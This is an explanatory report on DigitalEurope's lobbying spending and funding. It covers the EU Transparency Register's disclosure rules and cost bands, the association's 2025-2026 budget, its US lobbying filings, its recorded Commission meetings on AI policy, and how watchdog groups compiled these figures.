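# DigitalEurope's lobbying expenditure, funding and EU Transparency Register disclosures

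## DigitalEurope and what it declares in the EU Transparency Register

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association for digital industries and others that are becoming digital. It began in 1999 as EICTA. In February 2026 it reported having 43 national trade associations and 120 companies as members. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that its members include many of the large technology firms that also lobby the EU in their own names.

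The main public record of DigitalEurope's lobbying spending is its entry in the EU Transparency Register, a database in which organisations that seek to influence EU policy describe themselves and their spending. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run the register together. DigitalEurope's registration number, 64270747023-20, also appears on its letterhead, for example in its *Memorandum* (2025) to members about the 2026 budget. Registrants estimate their own lobbying costs, following the register's rules on what to include.

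### Who registers and what they gain

The present rules come from an agreement between the three institutions that took effect on 1 July 2021. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, any person, company, association or informal network can register if it tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. Besides meeting officials, this includes answering public consultations, running communication campaigns, drafting amendments and commissioning opinion polls. The rules do not cover, for example, unplanned encounters, legal advice that helps a client comply with existing law, or facts and data supplied at an institution's direct and specific request.

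Registration is voluntary, but a trade association would struggle to work in Brussels without it. Commissioners and their personal staff, known as cabinets, meet only registered lobbyists. Parliament requires registration from anyone who wants to speak at a committee's public hearing or apply for an access badge for its buildings. Registration does not guarantee a badge, but once Parliament issues one, the holder's name automatically appears in the register entry.

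### Why a trade association reports costs and not its budget

The financial information a registrant must disclose depends on whose interests it represents. Companies and trade associations estimate what they spent on activities meant to influence the EU. Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients report their revenue from each client. Registrants that do not represent commercial interests, such as most NGOs and think tanks, report their total budget and main sources of funding. They also name every contributor whose payments exceed both €10,000 and 10% of that budget.

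Under the guidelines, a not-for-profit body that speaks for profit-making companies represents commercial interests, regardless of its legal form. The rules for that group therefore apply to DigitalEurope, whose members are companies and national industry associations. It must list its members but need not disclose how much each one pays. It also need not report its total income and spending, which it sets out for its members in a separate budget.

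The split dates from September 2021. Since then, as LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) explains, non-commercial registrants have no longer been able to enter a lobbying budget. This makes some comparisons in the register misleading. If an NGO and a trade association each had a budget of €3 million and spent a tenth of it on EU lobbying, the register would show €3 million for the NGO but €300,000 to €399,999 for the association. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, two groups that research corporate lobbying and campaign for stricter rules, want all registrants to provide the same information, including a lobbying budget. Trade associations can already disclose more than the minimum. Cefic, which represents the chemical industry, reports lobbying costs of €12.29 million out of a total budget of €47.3 million.

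### What counts as a lobbying cost

The estimate starts with staff's gross pay and benefits for the time they spend on lobbying. The registrant then adds a proportionate share of its office costs. In the guidelines' example, an organisation has 25 employees and office costs of €100,000, or €4,000 per employee. If lobbying takes up the equivalent of five full-time posts, the organisation declares €20,000 of its office costs. Campaigns, advertising, events and publications also count where they serve to influence EU policy, as do travel and the fees of outside consultants.

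Registered organisations should also declare part of the fees they pay to trade associations. If an association spends 60% of its time lobbying the EU, a registered member should declare 60% of its membership fee. The association also declares the costs that those fees paid for, so the same money can appear in two entries. The guidelines explicitly permit this to avoid understating the total. Adding DigitalEurope's declared costs to those of its corporate members therefore counts some money twice. This applies to the €49 million that Kroet reports for the ten largest technology spenders, which includes both DigitalEurope and companies that belong to it.

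The figure excludes any money spent on lobbying governments outside the EU, including the US government. A lobbying report filed with the US Senate names DigitalEurope as a foreign entity with a direct interest in American policy on digital trade, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, among other subjects.

The registrant then reports its lobbying costs by picking a cost band rather than giving an exact sum. The annexes to the European Union's 2021 agreement set out 33 bands. They are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide up to €3 million, €500,000 wide up to €7 million, and €1 million wide up to €10 million. The top band starts at €10 million and has no upper limit.

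### Dates, checks and penalties

Declared costs refer to the last financial year for which the registrant has closed its accounts. Every registrant must renew its entry at least once every twelve months, but there is no common date for doing so, and the register changes constantly. For example, an association that closes its accounts each December and updates its entry each October would enter its 2024 costs in October 2025, and the entry would still show them in September 2026. Staff numbers should describe the position at the time of the update, so dividing an organisation's costs by its number of lobbyists may mix two different years.

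The register's secretariat screens each new application before publishing it. It can examine any entry at any time and ask how the registrant arrived at its estimate. Anyone may file a complaint with supporting evidence within a year of the alleged breach. A registrant that misses its compulsory annual update faces suspension and, 15 working days later, removal.

The code of conduct requires complete and accurate information, and the heaviest penalty for breaching it is removal from the register with a ban on registering again for up to two years. The secretariat can also publish the measure, but it cannot impose a fine. LobbyControl argues that this lowers the quality of the data and that only a legally binding register would make fines possible. Removal would still hurt a trade association, which would lose its meetings with commissioners. But if a complaint is mainly about inaccurate information,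 a registrant that corrects its entry within 20 working days of being told about it stays on the register. An organisation that understates its costs therefore risks little beyond having to correct them. The checks do have some effect, since nine corporate registrants raised their declared costs after a complaint by the two campaign groups in 2025.

### How a band and a headcount become single numbers

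Press reports seldom mention bands and instead give one sum and one number of lobbyists. The entry of another technology association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), shows how such figures arise. ITI declared costs of €600,000 to €699,999 for the year from December 2022 to November 2023, and twelve people, equal to six full-time equivalents. The *ITI* data card on LobbyFacts, a website where Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have archived the register's data since 2012, preserves the entry as of 16 February 2024.

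A full-time equivalent (FTE) converts part-time work into full-time posts. The register's form has five options for the share of time each person spends on lobbying: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Twelve people at 50% add up to 6 FTE, as do three people at 100%, three at 75%, one at 25% and five at 10%. An office with no full-time lobbyists can therefore have the same total as one with three.

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory generally use the lower end of each band for lobbying costs. ITI's entry thus becomes "€600,000 and six lobbyists", although its estimate may have been almost €700,000, nearly 17% more. In the band that starts at €1 million, the gap can reach almost 25%. This method also distorts changes over time, since a rise from €699,000 to €701,000 appears as an increase of €100,000, while a rise from €601,000 to €699,000 doesn't appear at all.

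### DigitalEurope's declared figures

The earliest figure for DigitalEurope in the press coverage comes from *The Lobby Network* (2021), a study of the technology sector by the same two campaign groups. Citing the study, Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly 100m a year lobbying the EU* reports that DigitalEurope spent €1.25 million, more than any other business association in the sector. DOT Europe and BSA, the next largest, spent €500,000 each. The study's ten largest corporate spenders each declared at least €1.75 million.

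When the groups repeated the exercise in October 2025, DigitalEurope was among the ten largest technology spenders of any kind. Kroet ranks it seventh, behind Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm and Google and ahead of Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that its declared costs had risen by €1.25 million since 2023, while Kroet puts the rise at €1.2 million. Neither article gives the cost band DigitalEurope declared. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* doesn't give it either, but describes a chart from the study in which the six organisations below the top four range from €4.5 million to €2 million.

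| Date of count | DigitalEurope's declared lobbying costs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.25 million | Computer Weekly |
| 2023 | €1.25 million less than in October 2025 | Marinescu |
| October 2025 | Seventh among technology spenders; exact band not reported | Kroet |

None of these articles gives the costs DigitalEurope declared in 2023, so the rise can be added to the 2021 figure only if DigitalEurope declared the same costs in both years. The rise is also approximate. If the two groups again used the lower ends of the bands, and both bands were €250,000 wide, the real increase in declared costs could be anywhere between about €1 million and €1.5 million. Declared costs can change because an association revises how it estimates them as well as because it lobbies more.

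DigitalEurope leads more clearly in access to Parliament. Marinescu reports that it held 27 badges in the October 2025 count, against 16 for Google, 11 for Microsoft and 10 for GSMA Europe, the mobile operators' association. That is about one in sixteen of the 437 badges held across the digital sector.

Badges are a poor guide to the amount of lobbying, however. Under the guidelines, everyone with a badge belongs in the headcount, so DigitalEurope should have listed at least 27 people at the time. If each had spent 10% of their working hours on lobbying, the lowest share on the form, the total would have been only 2.7 FTE. Similarly, ASD, the European association of the aerospace and defence industries, holds 14 badges but declares only 2.25 FTE, explaining that 18 of its staff spend between 10% and 50% of their time on advocacy. LobbyControl doubts that ASD's declared costs are plausible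 even with that explanation. DigitalEurope's 27 badges show that more of its people than Google's had access to Parliament, but not how many hours they spent lobbying there.

The coverage of the October 2025 count does not give DigitalEurope's FTE figure or total headcount, and it does not mention EU grants. Registrants declare their lobbying costs as a band, but they must give the source and exact amount in euros of any EU grant that contributes to their operating costs. They do not have to declare payments for goods or services they sell to EU institutions under public procurement contracts. An association that runs an EU-funded project should also exclude the project's costs, and the time of staff who work only on it, from its lobbying figures.

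## What the association's own budget shows about its income and spending

DigitalEurope's most detailed account of its finances is *Approval of budget 2026* (2025), a memorandum to its members dated 11 December 2025 and available on the association's public file server. The Executive Board had unanimously approved the budget, and members had until 16 January 2026 to vote on it. The figures are unaudited. Those for 2025 are a forecast from three weeks before the year ended, and those for 2026 are a plan.

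### Where the money comes from

DigitalEurope expected an income of €9.24 million for 2025 and budgeted €10.08 million for 2026. Membership fees make up about 74% in both years.

| Income | 2025 forecast | Share | 2026 budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | €6,831,983 | 74.0% | €7,448,898 | 73.9% |
| External projects | €1,326,401 | 14.4% | €1,481,103 | 14.7% |
| Sponsorship | €732,000 | 7.9% | €900,000 | 8.9% |
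| Interest and other | €203,330 | 2.2% | €105,251 | 1.0% |
| Policy-related projects | €142,300 | 1.5% | €142,300 | 1.4% |
| Total | €9,236,014 | | €10,077,551 | |

The expected rise in fee income is based on six net new corporate members and a 2.4% increase for inflation. A year earlier, in its *Budget 2025 memorandum* (2024), DigitalEurope had told members that it needed no additional fee increases in the foreseeable future, though this apparently did not exclude adjustments for inflation. It had planned for five net new corporate members in 2025. Fourteen members joined, but fee income was within about €3,000 of the budget, possibly because other members left or because companies that joined during the year paid reduced fees.

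Sponsors help pay for events such as the Masters of Digital conference. The 2025 forecast for sponsorship is almost five times the €150,000 in the original budget, partly because DigitalEurope changed its accounting. It used to subtract the cost of events from sponsorship income, and now reports the two separately. But the spending line that includes events rose by only about €303,000, while sponsorship rose by €582,000, so sponsors probably also paid more than expected. The 2026 budget adds income from "executive engagement". The memorandum does not describe this service or name the sponsors.

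### Who pays for the projects

DigitalEurope records income from external projects as a net budget for staff costs. The money therefore pays staff who work on the projects, and the figure probably excludes sums that go to project partners.

At least some of DigitalEurope's project funding comes from the EU. Its *Projects* page describes its projects as "European and privately funded". The European Commission funded two of the listed projects, a four-year project on blockchain skills and another on software skills, through the Erasmus+ education programme. It also funded *Data Space for Skills*, a project DigitalEurope launched with 13 partners in 2022 to prepare a common system for sharing data on skills. That money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme separate from the association despite the similar name.

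DigitalEurope also coordinates a successor project, *DS4Skills-GO*, which runs until December 2027. The Open University of Catalonia (UOC) records €225,536.74 for its part in the project and lists DigitalEurope as the funder. This is most likely EU money that DigitalEurope passes on, since the record also cites a Digital Europe Programme call. The European Commission's definition of a coordinator also includes redistributing the funds in a project with several beneficiaries.

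The Commission publishes the grants it manages in its Financial Transparency System, with the amount, the department responsible and, where available, the coordinator. Those amounts are hard to compare with DigitalEurope's budget because, according to the Commission, the system shows awards made in a given year rather than payments. A three-year grant could therefore appear in full under one year, including money meant for other partners. The memorandum does not divide project income between EU and private funders, so the EU's share of the €1.33 million is unknown.

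Future grants may be harder to trace, because a search for DigitalEurope's name alone could miss those awarded to a new legal entity for its projects. DigitalEurope (2024) proposed the entity in a presentation. National associations would vote in it, and corporate members would take part free of charge but without a vote. The slides describe the national associations' role as "EU controlled", perhaps because some EU programmes restrict funding for organisations controlled from outside the Union. Setting up the entity would cost about €40,000, and project funding would cover its other costs. By December 2025 DigitalEurope was referring to "our new legal entity".

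### What a corporate member pays

The memorandum does not state the membership fee, but the fee can be calculated from the money set aside for unpaid fees. For 2026, DigitalEurope budgeted €110,000 to cover two full memberships, or €55,000 each. The 2025 figures fit this: the association had set aside €108,409 for two memberships and expected to lose €54,205, almost exactly half.

This also fits DigitalEurope's (2026) statement that all its corporate members, 120 at the time, pay the same fee. At €54,205 each, they would pay €6.50 million, or 95% of the fee income forecast for 2025. That would leave about €327,000 for the 43 national associations to pay, an average of €7,600 each. For 2026, 126 companies at €55,000 each would pay €6.93 million and leave about €519,000. The calculation is rough because the number of members changes during the year and new ones may pay only part of the fee.

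DigitalEurope probably charges a standard membership fee, because its provision for unpaid fees treats a full membership as one standard amount. The word "full" means some members could still pay reduced rates. The €6.5 million total alone cannot confirm that everyone pays the same, since twenty companies paying €150,000 each and a hundred paying €35,000 each would produce the same sum.

Each company pays the same fee, about 0.6% of the association's income, which limits the influence it can gain by threatening to leave. DigitalEurope (2024) states that corporate members have equal weight in internal decisions, regardless of size or revenue. National associations hold ten of the 20 seats on the Executive Board (DigitalEurope, 2025), although they probably pay less than a tenth of the fees.

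Influence can still be unequal. DigitalEurope's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2024) commit the association to seeking consensus, which favours members with enough staff to attend many working groups and comment on many drafts. One member organisation may hold up to five chair or vice-chair positions across these groups. A €55,000 fee is less than 1% of the €7 million Microsoft declares for EU lobbying, but it could be a small company's whole lobbying budget. Any company can also pay more by sponsoring events, and DigitalEurope expects sponsorship to bring in as much as 16 full fees in 2026. None of this establishes that the largest companies decide its positions. The by-laws also provide for minority positions, subject to the Director General's final approval. Records of who proposed and amended each position would be better evidence of influence than the fee.

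### Where the money goes

Staff account for 78% of the spending forecast for 2025 and 79% of the spending planned for 2026.

| Spending | 2025 forecast | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | €7,366,770 | €8,478,553 |
| Memberships, policy outreach and events | €896,654 | €914,587 |
| Office | €667,548 | €846,625 |
| IT and supplies | €245,355 | €250,262 |
| Travel and expenses | €137,958 | €140,718 |
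| Legal and administrative fees | €124,819 | €107,315 |
| Telecoms, tax, interest and provisions | €33,288 | €33,953 |
| Total | €9,472,392 | €10,772,013 |

Staff costs are due to rise by €1.1 million, or 15%. DigitalEurope attributes this to indexation, a full year's pay for people it hired in 2025, and continued investment in its policy team. Office costs are rising because a rent-free period has ended.

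After allowing for unpaid fees, the 2026 budget has a deficit of €804,461. DigitalEurope plans to cover it from a surplus built up through savings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surplus would fall from €1.14 million to €333,118, while separate reserves of €847,863 would remain untouched. The remaining surplus and reserves would together cover less than six weeks of spending at the 2026 rate. The actual deficit may well be smaller, because DigitalEurope did better than planned every year from 2022 to 2025, a period for which it had budgeted deficits totalling €1.9 million. It expects to balance its budget in 2027.

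Members also influence how DigitalEurope uses and evaluates its staff. In a survey on the 2026 priorities, which had 138 responses, the Digital Simplification Package and implementation of the AI Act received the most votes, with 87 and 66 respectively. In its *Member satisfaction survey* (2025), DigitalEurope asked each organisation to rate the association's effectiveness on its main policy issues, and told members that their answers would feed directly into staff evaluation. According to the budget memorandum, staff performance remains tied to members' assessments of policy impact. This gives staff a reason to concentrate on influencing policy, though it does not show how many hours they spend on it.

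### Total spending and declared lobbying costs

DigitalEurope's declared lobbying costs in October 2025 were between €2 million and €4.5 million, judging by its place in the ranking of technology spenders. That is 21% to 48% of the €9.47 million in total spending forecast for 2025. The declared costs probably cover 2024, and DigitalEurope's spending has grown since 2019, so they were probably a somewhat higher share of total spending in 2024.

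A large gap between the budget and declared lobbying costs is expected, because only the budget includes funded projects, administration, advice to members and events with no lobbying purpose. The chemical association Cefic declares lobbying costs equal to 26% of its budget, so DigitalEurope's share is not unusually low by that comparison.

However, these items may not explain the whole gap. Subtracting all external project income and the entire line for memberships, outreach and events still leaves about €7.25 million, and this probably subtracts too much, since some of those events probably count as lobbying. If the declared costs are accurate, between 38% and 72% of the remainder pays for something other than EU lobbying. An association that also serves its members could spend that much on other work, but the upper part of the range would be surprising for one that judges its staff by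 policy impact.

LobbyControl suspects that trade associations in general declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU. It cites CropLife Europe, the pesticide industry's association, which declared up to €1.5 million for 2025. CropLife says most of its budget goes to work such as advising members, conducting scientific studies and promoting open debate. LobbyControl replies that some of this could still count as lobbying, because the register's definition includes indirect lobbying. It is similarly unclear whether DigitalEurope's studies and closed-door roundtables count, although LobbyControl does not include DigitalEurope in its examples of possible under-reporting.

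Staff time records would resolve much of the uncertainty about how much DigitalEurope spends on lobbying. Suppose, using invented headcounts, that it had 60 employees whose lobbying added up to 20 full-time posts. Lobbying would then account for a third of the 2025 staff and office costs, or about €2.7 million, before adding events, travel or consultants. With 40 full-time posts, the figure would be €5.4 million. The register's secretariat could ask DigitalEurope for the real headcounts and for a list of the events and publications it left out.

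### Lobbying in the United States

Lobbying in Washington accounts for another part of the gap. DigitalEurope officially launched its US presence in September 2025 with a reception for about 250 people (DigitalEurope, 2025). Vivid Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that DigitalEurope had already hired a consulting firm in Maryland. The registration took effect on 27 January 2025 and lists artificial intelligence among the expected lobbying subjects.

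Vivid Strategies (2025) reported $30,000 in lobbying income from DigitalEurope for April to June 2025. A year at that rate would cost $120,000, around 1% of the association's spending, so the firm's fees would explain very little of the gap. That report and Vivid Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the following quarter both list the US AI Action Plan, the federal government's strategy for AI. Vivid Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, adds the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI technology abroad.

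DigitalEurope then registered to lobby in its own name, with effect from 16 March 2026, according to the US Senate (2026). DigitalEurope's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter names two lobbyists and two AI bills: the READ AI Models Act, on transparency and documentation for AI models, and the Expanding AI Voices Act, on skills, research and wider access to AI. The report lists no government bodies and refers to preparations for the next quarter. DigitalEurope's July 2026 report lists the same AI subjects and six bodies it lobbied on them, including the House of Representatives, the State Department and the Executive Office of the President.

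US law requires these reports every three months, with income or expenses estimated to the nearest $10,000, while the EU register requires only an annual cost band. American filers must also state, for each subject, which lobbyists worked on it and which chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted, a breakdown the EU register does not require. However, the American reports do not list meeting dates or the officials who attended, which the European Commission publishes for its high-level meetings.

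## Recorded meetings with the Commission on AI

The Commission has published its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists since late 2014. At first this covered commissioners, their cabinets and the directors-general who run its departments. Two decisions of 4 December 2024 replaced the original rules from the start of 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) applies to commissioners and cabinets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) places the same duties on all managers down to heads of unit, and allows them to meet only registered lobbyists. This increased the number of officials who must publish their meetings from 400 to around 1,500, according to Euronews (2025).

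The new rules make it hard to compare the number of meetings before and after 2025. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, counted 5,813 meetings between December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 over a similar period at the start of the previous Commission. An association's count of published meetings could therefore have more than doubled even if it met the Commission no more often than before.

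### What an entry contains

Each entry gives the date, place and subject of a meeting, the officials who took part and the organisations they met. Since 2025 the Commission has also had to publish minutes with the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. The deadline for both is two weeks after the meeting. The Commission does not publish the names of the individual lobbyists, and neither decision requires it to publish the papers they bring.

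Some contacts do not have to be recorded. The exemptions are largely those of the register itself, and include social occasions and submissions based on an EU grant agreement, which DigitalEurope could make as a coordinator of EU-funded projects. Public events are also exempt, so a commissioner can speak at the association's annual conference without recording a meeting. The rules also do not cover meetings with staff below head of unit.

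Subject lines can be too vague to show whether a meeting was about AI. LobbyFacts lists two meetings on 24 January 2024 for ITI, another technology association. One, with a vice-president's cabinet, is listed as "AI", and the other, with Roberto Viola, the head of the department responsible for digital policy, as "Digital issues". A search for "AI" would miss the second meeting even if it was mostly about the AI Act. The Commission also used to sort meetings by topic, but Kergueno reports that it stopped in 2024.

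There are few minutes from the years when the EU negotiated the AI Act. In February 2024, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a complaint that the Commission did not always record what its senior officials discussed with lobbyists. Published notes can also lack detail. In *Commissioners' meeting with industry regarding "Omnibus"*, a request for documents, the applicant complains that the notes name general topics such as simplification but omit what industry asked for and why.

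### DigitalEurope's meeting of 15 April 2025

The published analyses of Commission meetings do not give a total for DigitalEurope. For 2020 to 2024, when the EU drafted and negotiated the AI Act, they cover industry as a whole or individual companies. For 2025, when attention had moved to implementing and simplifying the law, a request for documents identifies one DigitalEurope meeting on AI.

Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory made the request on 26 May 2025. It covers 17 meetings between technology companies or associations and the cabinet of Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection. DigitalEurope's meeting took place on 15 April. The request doesn't include the year, but it must be 2025 because McGrath took office only in December 2024.

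The stated subjects were competitiveness, simplification, AI, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the "28th regime" and the Digital Fairness Act. The 28th regime is a planned set of company rules that firms could choose instead of national ones, and the Digital Fairness Act is a planned consumer protection law for online services. With six subjects to cover, the meeting may have spent only a few minutes on AI. AI was a listed subject at only two of the other 16 meetings, one with IBM and one with Microsoft. The Digital Fairness Act was listed far more often, as expected for a cabinet that deals with consumer protection.

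Hoedeman asked for agendas, correspondence, preparatory documents and any minutes beyond the published summaries. The Commission should have replied by 18 June. It extended the deadline to 9 July, missed it and apologised. In October Hoedeman asked for an internal review, and the Commission then missed two more deadlines, the second on 20 November. It released 19 files at least 25 weeks after the request.

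One file is a briefing for a meeting between McGrath and DigitalEurope. Its title refers to the commissioner, while the title of the equivalent file for Apple refers to the head of cabinet, so DigitalEurope may have met McGrath in person. However, the request describes all 17 meetings as being with the cabinet. The titles of 18 of the 19 files, including this one, contain the word "Redacted", so the Commission removed material from almost every file it released. The titles do not show what it removed or whether it refused to release other documents.

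This meeting is weak evidence of how often DigitalEurope discussed AI with the Commission. The request covers one cabinet over four months, and the commissioner in charge of the AI Act was Henna Virkkunen, not McGrath. Her meetings and those of the department under her would be more informative. The meeting also took place seven months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

### What DigitalEurope told its members about 2025

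DigitalEurope claimed much wider access in the December 2025 memorandum that accompanied its budget. It told members that 35 ministers, 46 chief executives and 11 of the 27 commissioners had "engaged directly in our activities" that year. It also held 12 closed-door roundtables with more than 150 participants in total, and was arranging a meeting between chief executives and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

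These numbers cannot be checked directly against the Commission's list. "Engaged" could mean a private discussion about the AI Act, which would need an entry, or a speech at a public conference, which would be exempt. A closed-door roundtable probably needs an entry if a commissioner or manager attends to discuss policy, since the exemption is for public events. The memorandum does not list the commissioners or the roundtable attendees.

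AI Act implementation is among DigitalEurope's top priorities for 2026. It plans to involve more chief executives and set up a team to coordinate campaigns that year to increase its influence on senior policymakers.

The memorandum also lists "our industries' key wins" of 2025. Two concern EU legislation on AI: the delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

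DigitalEurope listed the delay as "granted" before it was law. The Commission had proposed it three weeks earlier, on 19 November, and DigitalEurope (2025) looked ahead to the negotiations in its response that day. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reports that the Council formally adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus only in mid-2026.

The wins on this list are outcomes DigitalEurope wanted, but they might have happened without its lobbying. Many others wanted the delay too. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls the need for one "widely acknowledged", which makes it harder to credit any single organisation. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply with the high-risk rules were late. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability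 Directive, so the meeting with McGrath's cabinet two months later cannot have prompted that decision, though earlier contacts might have contributed.

Other items on the list, such as NATO's 5% spending target and the US government's reversal of its AI export controls, are even harder to attribute to a Brussels association. DigitalEurope also had a reason to present the year favourably, since it was asking members to approve a deficit budget. It may still have influenced the two EU decisions on AI. It could have supplied arguments that officials used, or made a delay easier to defend by showing that companies from many industries supported it.

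Better evidence would connect a particular request to a particular change. The memorandum's closest example is on sustainability reporting. According to the memorandum, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) tabled eight of DigitalEurope's 13 amendments, though this does not mean that Parliament adopted them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare lobbying papers with the text of the Digital Omnibus, as campaigners have done.

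### How industry's meetings compare

Several counts put DigitalEurope's access in context, but they cover different groups and officials. Corporate Europe Observatory published two press releases about the AI Act negotiations in late 2023. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* covers the Commission, and the earlier release adds a figure for Parliament. AppleInsider reports a count of meetings held by five large technology companies. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) cites the news outlet Table.Media's analysis of cabinet meetings on all subjects.

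| Period | Meetings counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | High-level Commission meetings on AI | 86% with industry | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| 2023 | MEPs' meetings on the AI Act | 66% with corporate interests | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| January to June 2025 | Commission meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 58 of 146 mentioned AI | AppleInsider |
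| December 2024 to April 2025 | All published Commission meetings | 492 of 5,813 mentioned digital policy | Kergueno |
| Current Commission, to early 2026 | Cabinet meetings on all subjects | 40% with companies, 29% with trade associations, 16% with NGOs | The Good Lobby |

The 86% figure is for industry as a whole, so it probably includes trade associations such as DigitalEurope as well as large technology companies. Neither press release gives the number of meetings used to calculate it. Both came out before the end of 2023, so the figure cannot cover the full year. Some imbalance is to be expected, because most of the AI Act's obligations fall on companies. But 86% is well above the 69% of cabinet meetings that companies and trade associations account for across all subjects, although the two counts cover different years and officials.

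The 58 meetings about AI are 40% of the five companies' total of 146. The figures don't show how much access other groups had. The companies' individual totals add up to 170, so some meetings included more than one of them. DigitalEurope is not one of the five, and a meeting it held on behalf of its members would probably be missing from the count unless one of these companies also attended. According to 9to5Mac, the study behind the figures describes them as almost certainly underestimates, because the publication rules apply only to senior officials.

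### Errors and gaps in the meeting data

In October 2026 the Financial Times published an analysis that combined the EU Transparency Register with meeting data from the Commission and Parliament. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports its main results. Since the European elections of June 2024, Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. Google had held 22 meetings on the Digital Omnibus alone. Companies and trade associations accounted for more than 63% of all meetings with registered organisations. The environmental groups WWF, with 431 meetings, and Transport & Environment, with 410, had met policymakers more often than Google. Andersen adds that environmental groups still struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy, so frequent meetings do not guarantee influence.

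The newspaper describes its figures as estimates. It found errors and incomplete entries in the meeting records, reviewed the material by hand and checked some of the results. It also found about 29,000 meetings between MEPs and unregistered organisations. Commissioners and Commission managers are not supposed to meet unregistered organisations.

The results also depend on method. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports a separate analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce, which counted only Commission meetings, from 2025 to September 2026. American companies held 5.5 meetings per registered company and European ones 2.4. The gap narrowed to 1.6 times when Emerce excluded American groups registered at a European address, including Google, Amazon and Meta.

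Some Commission meetings appear in the data late or not at all. In March 2025, Euronews (2025) found that some commissioners had not published their meetings or did not seem to have kept their lists up to date. In December, Euronews (2025) reported that an investigation into the tobacco industry had found at least eight meetings between the industry and the Commission's trade department in 2023 and 2024 that were missing from public records. Some of these may have involved officials whom the rules did not yet cover.

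Other errors inflate the meeting count. In July 2024 LobbyFacts warned that it was listing some meetings twice, apparently because it counted a meeting again when the Commission edited its entry.

Inconsistent names are a further problem, especially in Parliament. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* explains that MEPs' meetings are hard to match to the register because MEPs record the same organisation under different names. DigitalEurope is particularly easy to misidentify because its name is sometimes written as two words, like the EU's Digital Europe Programme, as in the title of the Commission's own briefing for McGrath. Searching for "DigitalEurope" could therefore miss some of the association's meetings, while searching for "Digital Europe" could include meetings about the programme.

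## How watchdogs used the figures and how DigitalEurope replied

Most published comparisons of DigitalEurope's declared lobbying costs come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and rely on their LobbyFacts archive.

### How LobbyFacts keeps old figures

The EU Transparency Register releases a file of its entries every day, and the archive keeps a copy, according to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*. When an organisation updates its entry, the new costs replace the old ones on the official site, but the archive keeps both. For example, LobbyControl could show that the food company Danone cut its declared costs from €400,000–€499,999 to €50,000–€99,999 in February 2026.

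Journalists also rely on the LobbyFacts archive. DeSmog's *EU Investigating Agribusiness Lobby Group Copa-Cogeca Over Potential Transparency Breach* (2022), which covered a complaint about the farming lobby, pointed readers to LobbyFacts because the EU did not appear to publish past figures itself.

LobbyFacts copies the register's data without correcting it, so errors in declarations remain in the archive. It shows no data from 20 September 2021 to 12 May 2022, when registrants were moving to a new format and the daily files lacked some financial information. Several hundred organisations have also registered more than once under different numbers, which can split their history across separate entries. Anyone can check a current figure against the official register, but older figures are harder to verify independently of the two groups.

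### DigitalEurope in the groups' studies

The groups have added up the technology sector's declared lobbying costs three times. *The Lobby Network* gave the 2021 total, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) updated it. TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025), among other reports, gives the results of the October 2025 study.

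Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) and LobbyControl's 2026 edition cover all industries but include only companies and associations declaring at least €1 million. The technology subtotal for 2025 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025).

| Date of data | Scope | Registrants | Declared lobbying costs | DigitalEurope's place |
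|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Technology | 612 | €97 million | Largest business association |
| 2023 | Technology | 651 | €113 million | Not singled out |
| February 2025 | All industries, €1 million or more | 162 | €343 million, including €67 million for technology | Not singled out |
| October 2025 | Technology | 733 | €151 million | Seventh |
| May 2026 | All industries, €1 million or more | 173 | €381.75 million, including €73 million for technology | Not singled out |

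DigitalEurope declared at least €2 million in October 2025, so it should be one of the 23 technology registrants in the 2026 league table. The €151 million in the October 2025 study also covered hundreds of smaller registrants, so the €73 million for those 23 does not indicate a fall in spending.

All five totals use the lower end of each cost band, except for the lowest band, which starts at zero. For that band, the groups used the midpoint of about €5,000 in 2023, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* describes the same method for 2025. Meta is already in the highest band, so the totals don't capture any further growth in its spending.

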